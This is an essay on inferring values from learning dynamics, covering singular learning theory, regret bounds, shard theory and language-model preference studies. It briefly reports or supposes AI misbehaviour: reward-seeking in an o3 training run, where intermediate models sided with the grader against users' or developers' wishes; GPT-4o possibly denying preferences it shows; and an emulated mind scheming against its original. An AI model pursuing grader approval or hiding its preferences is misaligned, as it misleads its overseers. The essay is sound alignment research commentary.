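# Using learning theory to infer the values of humans and of trained AI models

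## The question and the concepts it needs

Learning theory is the branch of mathematics and computer science that studies systems whose behaviour changes with experience and tries to prove how they will end up behaving. Most of its results concern performance, such as how accurate a classifier will be on new cases or how many examples it needs. A newer and far less settled use would be to derive a system's values, meaning what it will pursue, from a description of how it learned. It might then be possible to measure how far an AI model's values are from a person's. Baker (2023) proposed research on this comparison in *My Hopes for Alignment*, reasoning that human brains and machine-learning systems are both learning machines. No one has yet derived the values of a person or a leading AI model in this way.

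Brains resemble artificial neural networks, but only loosely. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes a model that Steve Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, developed from the neuroscience literature. In this model, one part of the brain learns from experience during the animal's lifetime, much as an artificial neural network does, while another part, mostly hardwired, supplies the reward signals that shape the learning. If that is roughly right, at least some of the vocabulary of machine learning applies to the brain. That vocabulary is easier to learn by studying networks, because we can observe every quantity in them directly.

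### Learning as the adjustment of parameters

A neural network is a formula with adjustable numbers in it, its parameters. Training changes the parameters and leaves the rest of the formula alone. Large models have billions of them, but one is enough to show the procedure. Suppose a program predicts a taxi fare as w times the distance in kilometres, that w starts at 1, and that the training data hold a single ride of 2 kilometres, which cost 6 euros. The program predicts 2 euros and misses by 4. The loss, the number that measures error on the training data, is in this case the squared miss, 16. Raising w would lower it, and calculus gives the slope: −16 per unit of w. The usual learning rule, gradient descent, moves every parameter a small step against the slope:

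θ_new = θ_old − η∇L(θ_old)

Here θ stands for all the parameters, L for the loss, ∇L for the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter, and η for the step size. With η at 0.1, one step takes w from 1 to 2.6 and the loss falls to 0.64. The next step takes w to 2.92 and the loss to about 0.03. This is supervised learning, in which the data contain the right answers.

A learner generalises when it does well on cases outside its training data. The taxi program has learned a rate of about 3 euros a kilometre, so it will quote about 120 euros for a 40-kilometre trip to the airport. If the city has a flat airport fare, that quote will be badly wrong, and the error would not have shown up in the training loss.

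*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) lists four ingredients of any deep learning system: an architecture, a dataset, an objective and a learning rule. All four are explicit, and an experimenter can record every parameter and every gradient during training. According to the paper, the outcome is hard to predict because the four interact in complex ways. Nobody has comparable access to a brain, where the closest counterparts to parameters are the strengths of the connections between neurons.

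Reinforcement learning trains a model using a score instead of right answers. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) trained a network on a simple task in which a mouse moves around an 11-by-11 grid that holds one piece of cheese. The network takes in the layout and outputs a probability for each of the four moves. This rule from observations to actions is its policy. Reaching the cheese earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode; every other step earns 0. The return is the episode's total reward with later rewards discounted, so a mouse that reaches the cheese on step T gets γ^(T−1), where γ is between 0 and 1. After each batch of episodes, an update shifts the network's parameters to make moves that preceded high returns more probable.

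Take γ to be 0.9 and put the cheese five steps away. The shortest path has a return of 0.9⁴, or 0.656. A mouse that dawdles and arrives on step 12 gets 0.9¹¹, or 0.314. The shortfall of 0.342 is the regret from that starting position. For a policy as a whole, Elliott and colleagues define regret as

G(w) = R_max − R(w)

where w is now the full set of parameters, R(w) is the expected return of the policy they produce, averaged over starting positions and over chance in the moves, and R_max is the best expected return that any setting of the parameters can reach. Raising return and lowering regret are therefore the same thing. The grid has only 14,520 possible states, which made it possible to compute both terms exactly. Outside toy worlds R_max is usually unknown, and regret turns up in theorems more often than in measurements.

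### How language models are trained

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, go through both kinds of learning in sequence, and the parameters carry over from one stage to the next.

In pre-training, the model predicts each next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of internet text. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. If the text reads "The capital of France is Paris" and the model assigned "Paris" a probability of 0.2, the loss for that token is 1.61. At a probability of 0.5, it would be 0.69. Developers then fine-tune the model, starting with the same next-token training on a much smaller set of demonstrations, such as examples of helpful answers.

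Reinforcement learning comes after that. The prompt takes the place of the mouse's grid, the response takes the place of its moves, and the model is the policy. The reward can come from human preferences: people compare pairs of responses, a separate reward model learns to predict their choices, and its predictions serve as the score. Or it can come from a program that checks a mathematical answer or runs tests on a piece of code. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, write the objective for the checkable case as

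J(θ) = E[r(x, y)]

the average reward r over prompts x from the training distribution and responses y that the model samples. Practical versions add various devices to keep training stable, but this is the core.

In the talk *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, Hoogland (2025) points out that developers use the same methods to make models well behaved as they do to make them capable, but with different data. He concludes that data matter more than architecture in determining what a model learns. He argues that training one architecture on different datasets gives completely different models, and that different architectures trained on the same data often develop very similar internal representations. The second claim is shakier because, as Simon and colleagues note, the apparent convergence depends heavily on the measure of similarity used.

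The order of the training stages matters when inferring what a model pursues. The network that controlled the mouse had to learn everything from the reward for reaching cheese. A language model has already learned habits from human writing when reinforcement learning begins, and the reward modifies those habits.

### Reward and what the learner pursues

Reward is a number that training uses to change a system, and it can differ from what the system goes on to pursue. In everyday life, too, people often come to pursue something other than what first rewarded them. *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* (Allport, 1937) describes a student who takes a course because his college requires it, it pleases his parents, or it meets at a convenient hour, and who becomes absorbed in the subject, perhaps for life. His interest remains after the original inducements have gone. Allport held that the bond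 between an adult motive and its origin is "historical, not functional".

A sceptic can reply that the student has only exchanged one reward for another, since he now enjoys the subject itself. Allport's anecdotes cannot rule this out, because the student's brain still produces reward signals after the course ends. But they do make it hard to believe that the reward that started a habit reliably indicates what the person wants ten years later.

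The reward and the policy are more cleanly separated in a network. The training program computes the reward, and the policy keeps running without it after training ends. We also can't tell from a perfect score what the policy has learned. Suppose the cheese was always in the top-left corner during training. A policy that goes straight to the cheese and one that goes straight to the top-left corner would earn identical returns, both with zero regret. We could tell them apart only by moving the cheese.

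Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, drew the distinction for deep reinforcement learning. He argued that rewarding an agent for picking up trash strengthens the internal routines that recognise trash, seek it and put it away, but does not give the agent a statement of how good tidiness is. He predicted that such agents would not come to value the reward signal primarily and for its own sake.

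That prediction now has some evidence against it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) reports a test that fine-tunes a model on synthetic documents to change its beliefs about what the grader rewards, sets those beliefs against what users or developers want, and counts how often the model takes each side. Intermediate versions of a model from an OpenAI o3 reinforcement-learning run without safety training often sided with the grader on coding and alignment tasks, and did so more as training went on. A model might side with the grader for some further reason, without valuing reward for its own sake. The result doesn't undermine the general distinction, but it still makes it unsafe to assume that a trained system never pursues reward itself.

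*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) sets out rival forecasts of what powerful AIs will pursue: reward, a patchwork of context-dependent patterns, or some almost arbitrary long-term goal. All of these are compatible with behaviour that scores well in training. De Font Reaulx raises a separate puzzle about humans in a set of lecture slides. Whatever plays the part of reward in people should be simple enough to correspond to an innate signal, but also something a person is trying to achieve. It is not obvious that any one thing meets both conditions.

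### Why "value-like disposition"

We can naturally say that Allport's student came to value his subject, but the word is riskier when applied to a network. In ordinary speech, a value is something a person would stand by on reflection, and nobody knows whether a language model has anything like that. In reinforcement learning, the word already has a technical sense, the return an agent can expect from a given state. Readers may also picture a utility function, a numerical ranking of outcomes, when the system may contain only habits triggered by particular situations. In the online dialogue *Singular learning theory and bridging from ML to brain*, kave and Baker discuss deriving the format in which a mind holds its values from a theory of how it learns, instead of assuming that the format is a utility function. What values are is an open question even for people. *Computational anatomy of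 human values* (2023) takes it as plain that human values exist and guide action, but still asks what kind of thing they are computationally.

The term "value-like disposition" leaves these matters undecided. It means a lasting feature of a learned system that steers its choices toward some outcomes over others, whether or not that feature deserves the name "value". The term therefore covers more than what people usually call values. Allport also reports an experiment in which a researcher put collodion, a sticky solution, on the ears of rats, which made them scratch and clean their ears. A month after the experiment began, a microscope showed no trace of irritation, but the rats were still cleaning their ears far more than untreated ones. Few people would say the rats valued clean ears, but something they had learned was still steering their behavior. A theory that starts from learning has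 to begin with dispositions like this one before it can identify which of them are values.

### What learning theory can prove

Learning theory is the mathematical study of which solutions a learner reaches, how much data it needs and how it behaves on new data. The classical approach focuses on error. Its standard result is a generalisation bound, a guarantee that, with high probability, error on new data exceeds error on the training data by no more than a stated margin.

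Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, sets out the best-known version. It measures the capacity of a family of classifiers by the VC dimension k, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, which is the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way. Straight lines in a plane can divide three suitably placed points in all eight ways, but no set of four points allows all sixteen, so the VC dimension of lines is 3. With N training examples, and with probability at least 1 − δ,

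error on new data ≤ error on training data + √( C(k log(N/k) + log(1/δ)) / N )

where C is a fixed constant. Set C to 1 for illustration and neglect the small δ term. A million examples and a k of 100 then give a margin of about 3 percentage points. With a k of 100,000 the margin is 48 points, in a task where tossing a coin already gets half the answers right.

For large neural networks, such bounds are often too loose to be useful, because the capacity measure grows with the number of parameters and these networks commonly have far more parameters than training examples. A bound that exceeds the largest possible error is called "vacuous". The calculation also allows for every labelling the architecture could produce, regardless of which solutions gradient descent actually finds on natural data. Experiments by Zhang and colleagues, which Zhao reviews, show that deep networks can fit randomly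 assigned labels almost perfectly, so their capacity cannot explain their success on real labels.

Researchers have since tightened the guarantees in restricted settings. In *Escaping Parameter Space*, Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026) bound a network's test error without counting its parameters. They use a simple rule that labels an image by its nearest neighbours in the network's last hidden layer. They check whether this rule is accurate and agrees with the network, and whether the network's predictions stay stable when part of the training data is left out. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, their bound comes within 8 percentage points of the measured test error. Zhu and colleagues obtained the first non-vacuous bounds for billion-parameter language models fine-tuned on checkable rewards, within 6 to 11% of the models' measured accuracy. To do so, they had to make the fine-tuning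 update on average 14,796 times more compressible than an ordinary one, which somewhat reduced performance.

Zhu and colleagues prove a lower bound on expected reward for prompts like those in training, and extend it to other prompts where labelled examples are available. Even a perfectly tight bound of this kind would describe only the score. A model that pursues correct mathematics and a model that pursues the checker's approval could both satisfy it. Telling them apart requires theorems about which of several equally successful solutions a learner reaches, which is why Baker proposes using singular learning theory, a Bayesian theory of models in which many different parameter settings give the same function.

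## A proposal to prove that two learners share values

Baker is after a theorem that nobody has yet proved, or even stated precisely. *My hopes for alignment* sketches it in a footnote about two agents, Alice and Bob. Each has an architecture, a reward model that supplies its reward signals, and an environment in which it learns. At the end of training, Alice has a value system V_A and Bob has a value system V_B, neither of which has to be a utility function. The theorem would limit how far apart the two can be. We can write it as

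d(V_A, V_B) ≤ ε

where d is some measure of distance between value systems and ε depends on the two architectures, reward models and environments. A small ε should mean, roughly, that Bob tries to achieve what Alice tries to achieve. Baker would then let Alice be a very ethical human and solve for the reward model and environment that bring Bob close to her. The result would be an alignment guarantee: a proof, before anyone runs the training, that the AI system will end up pursuing what this person pursues.

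In the example of the mouse in the grid, let Alice be a network trained with cheese in random places, and Bob one trained with cheese always in the top-left corner. As before, both can score perfectly. The theorem would have to let us infer from the two set-ups that Alice came to pursue cheese and that Bob may have come to pursue the corner. Solving for Bob would mean finding how often his cheese must appear elsewhere before he reliably pursues cheese too. The remedy is easy to guess here, but it is much harder to find when Alice is a human, whose training environment was a childhood and whose reward signals come from brain circuits that nobody fully understands.

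Baker hopes for a theorem showing that Bob could learn to do good by Alice's standards, for a range of Alices wide enough to probably include humans. Such a theorem wouldn't require an exact description of any one brain. But Bob would have to infer from evidence which Alice he is dealing with, which is part of the original problem of inferring someone's values.

The distance d also has to be defined carefully. *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, a similar later proposal, argues that near-perfect alignment between a lesser and a greater intelligence must be possible in some cases, because one could scan a person's brain and run a faster copy of it. But it concedes that the copy might scheme against the original, for instance if the original forced it to work. The two have the same values in the everyday sense, since each wants to be free, but they are trying to bring about different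 things. Baker's gloss on d, that Bob should try to achieve what Alice tries to achieve, would count them as far apart on this point, while a measure that only compared the structure of the two minds would miss the difference.

### Regret bounds as alignment guarantees

This theorem is modeled on the work of Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment and whom Baker quotes at length. She defines regret as the difference between the expected utility an algorithm receives and what it would have received had it known its environment in advance, so her regret includes the utility lost while learning. The definition used for the mouse was slightly different, comparing a policy with the best one its network could express. An upper bound on regret is a performance guarantee. If the reward is aligned, meaning it measures what people actually want, the bound is to some extent an alignment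 guarantee too.

Suppose an assistant makes 10,000 decisions for a woman, each worth between 0 and 1 to her, and a theorem caps its total regret at 200. On average, it loses at most 0.02 per decision compared with an assistant that knew her world from the start. The theorem limits how badly the assistant can serve her if the numbers track what she cares about, though the assistant could still waste 200 decisions completely. If the numbers track only her ratings, the theorem limits only the shortfall in ratings.

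Kosoy argues that the condition "if the reward is aligned" need not make the argument circular, because in some learning protocols the algorithm has no direct access to the true reward. A regret bound for such a protocol would show that the algorithm does well according to a reward it had to learn about indirectly.

Baker likes this method but distrusts the theory Kosoy builds it on. Her programme starts from a formal definition of an agent with a utility function and has the AI infer the utility function of whoever created it. Baker complains that nobody has a working example of the agents her theory describes, and he would rather prove regret bounds for existing deep learning systems. He is also uneasy that the programme defines success by a theory of values in which people maximise utility functions. If that theory is wrong about people, the proof could be valid and the AI could still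 pursue the wrong thing.

In *d0themath's Shortform*, Baker, writing as d0themath, offers himself as a counterexample, saying that he does not act according to any utility function, including the one he would consider best. With unlimited time he might work out roughly what that function recommends and start doing it, but he has not done so. He would therefore rather derive the form of human values from how brains are built and develop. He adds a more practical reason, which is that several utility functions can fit one person's behaviour once we allow for her biases and lack of reflection, so something has to break the tie. Knowing the form in which brains hold values seems to him a better tie-breaker than a general preference for simple answers.

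This is a reasonable preference, but it still requires some philosophy. A theory that derived everything that steers a person's choices would include her cravings and nervous habits along with her kindness, and someone would still have to decide which of these Bob should share. Choosing a very ethical Alice helps, but even she presumably has habits she would not want to pass on.

### Why singular learning theory

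Baker had put singular learning theory (SLT) aside after attending a conference on it and trying some of its methods with poor results. As far as he remembered, the quantity he was estimating was too noisy. A hackathon project by Nina Rimsky and Dmitry Vaintrob changed his mind. They studied a small network that learns to add numbers the way a clock adds hours. SLT predicts that when a network's loss drops suddenly, its solution becomes more complex by the theory's own measure, and their measurements showed this pattern.

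A weekend's work on one small network is weak evidence, and Baker later scaled back his conclusions from it. In a comment under *My hopes for alignment*, he withdrew a claim about the network's error on new data because he had got the mathematics wrong. He also changed a statement that the experiment confirmed "all" of SLT's qualitative predictions on the subject to "lots of" them.

Another commenter raised the familiar worry that bounds from learning theory are mostly vacuous. Baker answered that SLT's results might do better, partly because they are at present equalities and not bounds. He also expected the special points that SLT studies to dominate the learning process and so make it easier to analyse. An equality can't be loose as an upper bound can, but SLT's equalities are exact only in the limit of unlimited data. Vaintrob, whose result had persuaded Baker, later argued in *SLT is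 a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* that for systems with as many dimensions as a neural network, the errors at finite data could be very large, even exponential in something like the number of parameters. If he is right, SLT's equalities avoid the looseness of bounds only by leaving a potentially large error term. Meanwhile, the bounds that Zhu and colleagues obtained have weakened the original worry, at least for scores.

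Baker names two further weaknesses. In 2023, SLT covered little of reinforcement learning, though Elliott and colleagues have since begun to fill that gap. It also works poorly on unrealisable problems, those in which no setting of the parameters exactly reproduces the source of the data. Brains and language models face such problems all the time. Baker answers that neural networks often learn well in these conditions anyway, so he bets that the theory will extend to them.

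### Prediction, design and matching

In their dialogue, kave and Baker split the plan into three problems. Prediction means working out in advance what algorithm a network will learn. Design means finding a training set-up that produces a chosen kind of algorithm and still gives a competitive system. Matching means knowing the human algorithm well enough to choose the right target.

Baker thinks prediction is the problem researchers are most likely to solve. He describes it as basically the mission of developmental interpretability, the study of how structure forms inside networks during training. For example, informal arguments already suggest that a network made of separate modules should count as less complex by SLT's measure, and he expects theorems to follow. Two years later, *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* still described the theory as seeking to use models' data and internal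 structure to predict how they generalise.

He expects design to be harder because it inverts a more natural problem. Matching depends on advances in whole brain emulation, which means reproducing a particular brain in software. He doesn't say whether design or matching is hardest, but matching seems harder because engineers can train a network many times with different set-ups and can't repeat a person's childhood.

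Brain emulation would supply the plan with data about what kind of learner a brain is. If it succeeded completely, it would make SLT unnecessary, because an emulated person already has a person's values. Baker thinks emulation alone would probably be enough for alignment, but he isn't sure that an emulated person could make itself much more intelligent without its values changing. He also worries that emulation researchers may concentrate on the brain's fixed structure, while his theorem is about how brains change as they learn. kave describes the plan, and Baker agrees, as trying to upload human values by building down from machine learning as well as up from the brain. kave contrasts it with ideas that are more immediately practical, such as training AI models to predict brain scans, but that don't guarantee what the resulting system is.

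### How far the theory might carry over to brains

The plan fails if SLT works for networks and not for brains. When kave asked how likely SLT is to usefully explain brains, given that it usefully explains neural networks, Baker said 80–95%. He told kave to ask again in six months, because people excited about a pet theory like to explain lots of things with it, though he said he was already adjusting for that.

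Baker's 80–95% is only his confidence that SLT would help with brains at all, assuming it succeeds with neural networks. He and kave establish that this confidence rests mainly on how well neural networks in general already predict findings in neuroscience. If SLT yields new insights about networks, some of them will probably also apply to brains. Baker thinks the amount of help depends mostly on a feedback loop in which theory improves brain emulation and emulation improves theory. kave, who despairs of experimental neuroscience, suggested that the loop was unlikely to work. Baker agreed, but called the problem technical, not philosophical. Someone who gave SLT even odds of succeeding with networks would put the chance of both at 40–48%, and success at both would still not provide a theory of values.

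Baker's underlying argument is that networks learn well both from right answers and from rewards, and it would be a strange coincidence if they did so for unrelated reasons. Many of the best architectures were also inspired by the brain, so he extends the argument to brains, with less confidence. SLT assumes little about the learner, and he thinks a brain almost certainly meets its central condition, that many different settings of the parameters produce the same behaviour. But the argument only works if SLT has correctly identified why networks succeed, and nobody can yet write the theory down for a brain. Baker would first need to know what events update the brain, which of its parts play the role of parameters, and whether its functions are smooth enough for SLT's mathematics to approximate them. A commenter on the dialogue suggested an easier place to start, the large literature on developmental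 stages in psychology and neuroscience that goes back to Jean Piaget's work on children.

### Reflection, capabilities and layers of abstraction

A theory of ordinary learning may no longer apply to a system that begins to think about its own goals and to manipulate its training process, a doubt Baker shares. He concludes that the guarantee has to hold from early in training, survive further training, and cover values that the system would keep on reflection. He sees little reason to expect deep learning to produce such stable values by default. He does expect human-like values to be stable when judged by their own standards, but adds that we won't know until we see what they are.

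The doubt applies to the theorem itself, because an ε that is small at one moment may not stay small. Baker told kave that an error in matching someone's utility function would compound as the AI modified itself, and that he didn't trust any theory to predict the damage. If each round of modification doubled the gap, a gap of 0.01 would grow to 0.64 after six rounds. He therefore wants Bob's values to have the same internal form as Alice's, hoping that both would then change in similar ways. The theorem as he sketches it would not prove that they would.

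A theory that predicts what networks learn might also help people build more powerful ones. Baker concedes that his work probably speeds up capabilities in expectation, though not by much. He argues that SLT had been around for some 20 years without attracting the engineers who might exploit it, and he means to aim his own work at values. By contrast, in his shortform, written as d0themath, he predicts that all current attempts at mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer the algorithms inside networks, do far more for capabilities than for alignment. He is not persuaded by the argument that interpretability researchers are too few to matter, though it is rather close to his own defence of SLT.

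The deepest objection concerns levels of abstraction. Jeremy Gillen, an alignment researcher whom Baker thanks for feedback on his post, argued that when a computation rests on many layers, you learn little about a high layer by understanding a low one. You can know everything about transistors and still know almost nothing about a program, because the program would run just as well on different hardware. He made the same point about artificial and biological neurons. Gillen was mainly criticizing interpretability research, but when a commenter applied the argument to Baker's hopes for SLT, he agreed and extended it to all of statistical learning theory. He said such work might be useful, but he saw a large and mysterious gap between a great learning theory and a solution to alignment.

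Baker replied that he was not making this mistake. He counted seven layers between transistors and the video game Tetris, and about 50 years between Alan Turing's thesis and the game, or roughly seven years per layer. He said that going from a theory of how structure, geometry and rewards determine a model's goals to a theory of values would cross only one layer.

He admits that the arithmetic is crude, but a more serious problem is that it assumes a theory that maps structure, geometry and rewards to goals. Nobody has such a theory, and finding one would solve most of the prediction problem. He could have pointed out that Gillen's comparison with transistors doesn't quite fit, because SLT's complexity measure describes how a whole region of parameter settings behaves rather than how single neurons do. But that measure is one number for each solution, and a network that pursues cheese could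 have the same number as one that pursues the corner.

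## Candidate definitions of a value and what each one measures

A woman smokes every day, mostly cigarettes that colleagues offer her, and she enjoys them. She says she wants to stop, and she takes a longer route home to avoid the shops that sell cigarettes. Whether she values smoking depends on which definition of a value we use, and researchers use at least six. Baker's distance between two value systems also has no meaning until we choose a definition.

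### Six accounts of one smoker

Economists usually define values in terms of choices. Suppose a person can compare any two outcomes, and whenever she prefers x to y and y to z, she also prefers x to z. We can then give every outcome a number, its utility, so that she always prefers the outcome with the higher number. We find her ranking by offering her pairs of outcomes and recording which she picks. The smoker's choices contradict each other, because she ranks smoking above abstaining when she accepts a cigarette and abstaining above smoking when she takes a detour. An economist can remove the contradiction by describing the outcomes more finely, so that accepting a colleague's cigarette and buying a packet count as different outcomes. But if the descriptions are fine enough, we can fit a ranking to almost any behaviour, and it then predicts nothing about situations she hasn't faced.

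Another definition equates the smoker's values with the reward signal that shaped her. An experimenter can log this signal in a network, but would have to record it in her brain. By this definition, she values smoking if cigarettes reliably trigger the signal, whatever she says. But two learners with the same reward history can pursue different things, as the mouse showed. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin et al., 2025), a study of language models' preferences, similarly warns against mistaking the kind of utility a reward model represents for the values of the language model it helps to train.

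Many reinforcement learners also build up an estimate of future reward, called a value function:

V(s) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

The value function V(s) is the expected discounted return from state s if the learner keeps its present policy. Some training methods keep V in a separate network, where an experimenter can read it, while others never compute it. V can be high both for states a learner wants and for states that merely lead to them. For example, a cigarette shop would have a high V for most smokers, though hardly anyone cares about the shop itself.

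Standard discounting has difficulty explaining why this smoker avoids the shop. Suppose a cigarette is worth 4 to her when she smokes it, and abstaining brings a benefit worth 10 ten days later. If γ is 0.9 per day, the delayed benefit is worth 3.49 when a colleague offers her a cigarette, so she smokes. A week earlier, the cigarette is worth 1.91 and the benefit 1.67, so she still prefers smoking and has no reason to avoid the shop. But people tend to discount hyperbolically, as Mazeika and colleagues note, which means dividing a reward by 1 + kD, where D is the delay. If k is 0.2 per day, the cigarette is worth 4 and the benefit 3.33 when she is offered it, but a week earlier the cigarette is worth 1.67 and the benefit 2.27. She would then smoke when tempted and also plan to avoid temptation. Standard discounting could also explain why she avoids the shop if seeing cigarettes made abstaining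 more unpleasant.

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed shard theory, and developed it with colleagues in the essay series *Shard Theory* (2022), as an account of how both people and AI systems acquire values. The theory does not assume that a person maximises any single quantity. Instead, past reinforcement builds up shards, which are influences on decisions that particular contexts activate. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, uses the example of a friend's smile. Seeing the smile activates the brain's reward centre, and the brain then strengthens the thoughts that led there, such as deciding to meet the friend or to tell a joke. This leaves a shard that favours friendship in similar situations.

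The smoker would have at least two shards. Coffee with colleagues activates one that favours smoking, and planning the walk home activates one that favours her health. The Alignment Forum's *Shard Theory* entry suggests modelling sophisticated shards as if they negotiated with each other, which might explain akrasia (acting against one's better judgement). This account of her behaviour is the most natural of the six, but it is very flexible, because we can always posit another shard after the fact. We can test it only by predicting from her history which contexts will make her smoke. *Shard Theory* (ErisApprentice, 2024) finds that the theory resembles what psychologists know about conditioning but leaves out top-down influences on learning. For instance, one frightening conversation with a doctor might reduce her smoking everywhere, including in places where nothing had ever discouraged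 it.

We could also define a value as an internal representation of a goal that, when edited, changes behaviour in the expected way. We can't tell from the story whether she has such a representation for smoking. An edit could also change her behaviour as expected without changing a value. If we altered her brain so that she believed there were cigarettes in the kitchen, she would walk to the kitchen, but we would have changed a belief and not her desire to smoke.

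Under the last definition, a person's values are only what she would endorse on reflection, given enough time and information. Her wish to stop is some evidence that she would endorse stopping. But *Alignment Revisited* (2025), which compares what language models claim with what they choose, notes that people's stated preferences tend to reflect ideals and socially desirable answers. For example, she may talk about quitting because her family approves. To measure endorsement properly, we would have to have her actually reflect, and the result might depend on who gave her the information and in what order. Animals that cannot reflect, such as Allport's ear-cleaning rats, have no values under this definition.

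### Observations that would separate the definitions

Suppose we secretly replaced her cigarettes with ones that taste the same but contain no nicotine. If nicotine supplies most of the reward, smoking should be less rewarding than she predicts, so the value her value function assigns to it should fall and she should smoke less. But if her smoking is a habit triggered by context, she could keep smoking after the reward is gone, as the rats kept cleaning their ears after the irritation was gone.

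Or we could send her to work for a month in a city where she meets none of the old cues but cigarettes are just as cheap. If a fixed ranking puts smoking first, she will buy cigarettes there. Shard theory predicts that she will smoke much less from the first day, before she has learned anything new, and smoke more again when she comes home. We could also ask her on Monday to choose whether she will smoke the following Monday, then compare her choice with what she does that day. A reversal would count against standard discounting and in favour of hyperbolic discounting or shards.

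To test reflection, we could offer her a treatment that permanently removes the craving. If she accepted after weeks of thought, her talk of stopping was probably sincere. But accepting the treatment is also a choice, so a ranking that includes her choices about her own future choices captures much of what reflection was supposed to add. We would still have to decide which of her choices were mistakes, and the ranking would depend on that decision.

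### *Utility Engineering*

Researchers have tested the ranking definition on AI more than any other definition, because a language model will answer thousands of questions cheaply. In the largest test, Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500 outcomes, ranging from "You receive a kayak" to a 10% fall in global poverty, and asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they would prefer. The models could answer only A or B. Since 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, the researchers used an algorithm to pick the pairs whose ranking was most uncertain. They presented each pair in both orders and repeated most questions ten times.

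They then fitted a random-utility model, which treats the utility of each outcome as a draw from a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the mean for x is 1 higher than the mean for y and both variances are 0.5, the formula gives Φ(1), or 84%. The variances allow for some inconsistent answers. If the fitted utilities also predict choices that played no part in the fitting, one ranking probably lies behind most of the answers.

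Models with greater capability, measured by scores on the broad multiple-choice exam MMLU, gave more coherent answers. Their answers were firmer, and the fitted utilities predicted their choices better. They also produced fewer cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Random choices would produce cycles in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models produced them in less than 1%. A linear readout of the models' internal activations also predicted the utilities, more accurately in larger models.

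Further tests compared the utilities with those of an agent that plans. In larger models, the utility of a gamble was closer to the average utility of its prizes. Mazeika and colleagues also wrote 20 scenarios in which one situation leads to another with a certain probability. As model size increased, the utilities of the earlier situations more closely resembled a value function computed from the later ones, but this pattern disappeared when the probabilities were unrealistic. On open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models' answers matched their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

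For each country, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve, U = a ln(N) + b, to the utility of N human lives. The curves implied that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Mazeika and colleagues add that GPT-4o may deny any such preference if asked directly.

### Rewording, reordering and neutral answers

Mazeika and colleagues tested how much the wording of the questions affected the rankings given by GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini. The rankings stayed strongly correlated across seven languages, typing errors, different phrasings, different labels for the options, and long software logs inserted before the question. The order of the options caused more difficulty. When models had no firm preference, some kept choosing A, or kept choosing B, regardless of which outcome was in that position. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as how the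 models express indifference, and averaging over both orders did make the utilities fit better. But averaging turns a constant "A" into an even split, so a system that weighs two outcomes and finds them equal looks the same as one that never weighs them.

*Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) reports that GPT-4o valued lives equally across countries when it could give a neutral answer, but the country ranking returned on a four-point scale with no neutral option. The ranking therefore looks like a tie-breaker, which may be a real feature of how the model answers when it has to choose. But "ten American lives for one Japanese life" is a poor description of a model that treats those lives equally when a neutral answer is available.

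Changing the situation described in a prompt has a larger effect than changing the wording. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026), the average language model was more than twice as likely to choose a premium product when the prompt framed the purchase as a pleasure instead of as functional. Calling the purchase a special treat instead of a normal purchase raised the rate by 248%, while paying with a gift card instead of a checking account raised it by 36%. People show similar effects. A single ranking of products can't account for these effects unless we describe the outcomes in more detail, whereas shard theory leads us to expect effects of this kind.

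Some apparent preferences may just be copied from people. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) describes two invented currencies, Tenits and Tanas, that exchange one for one. The prompt gave models examples of human choices that gave no evidence of which currency people liked, such as choosing 28 Tanas over 26 Tenits, since 28 is more money. The models, versions of ChatGPT and Qwen, still copied the human choices. A ranking fitted to their answers would show a preference for one currency that came from the prompt.

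Numerical judgments are not obviously more reliable than choices. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026), language models read a description of a person and make numerical judgments about her preferences. The paper concludes that no single stable utility function, measured in dollars, could reproduce the averages of those judgments. The preferences are the person's, so the result is better evidence about how models report preferences than about what models pursue.

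### From stated choices to actions

In most of these experiments, the model's choice had no consequences. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) instead made 20 models start on the tasks they chose. In one experiment, each model chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task and then performed it. Some tasks were tedious, such as sorting words or converting temperatures, and others were creative, such as writing crossword clues or metaphors. For the same length of output, models usually chose the shorter version more often when the task was tedious than when it was creative, and this difference was larger in more capable models. When models chose which questions to answer, they nearly always preferred those that called for the kind of abstract reflection they write when free to write anything.

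This aversion to tedium is hard to reconcile with defining values as training reward, because developers often reward models for tedious work. Wang and colleagues could not tell where the aversion came from, because they had no access to the models before fine-tuning. They also confirmed that coherence increases with capability. On choices between questions, the correlation between capability and preference cycles was −0.67. But several models strongly favoured whichever option appeared in a particular position. Without those models, the correlation was −0.60, and on choices between occupational tasks it shrank to −0.25, too weak to distinguish from zero with the 13 models left.

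*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) reports the hardest test for the ranking definition. Zhou and Ackerman fitted rankings to the choices of seven models, and the rankings predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for a competition whose sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model won. The model had ranked some of these outcomes high and others low. Other models judged the work without knowing which outcome it was for, and preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

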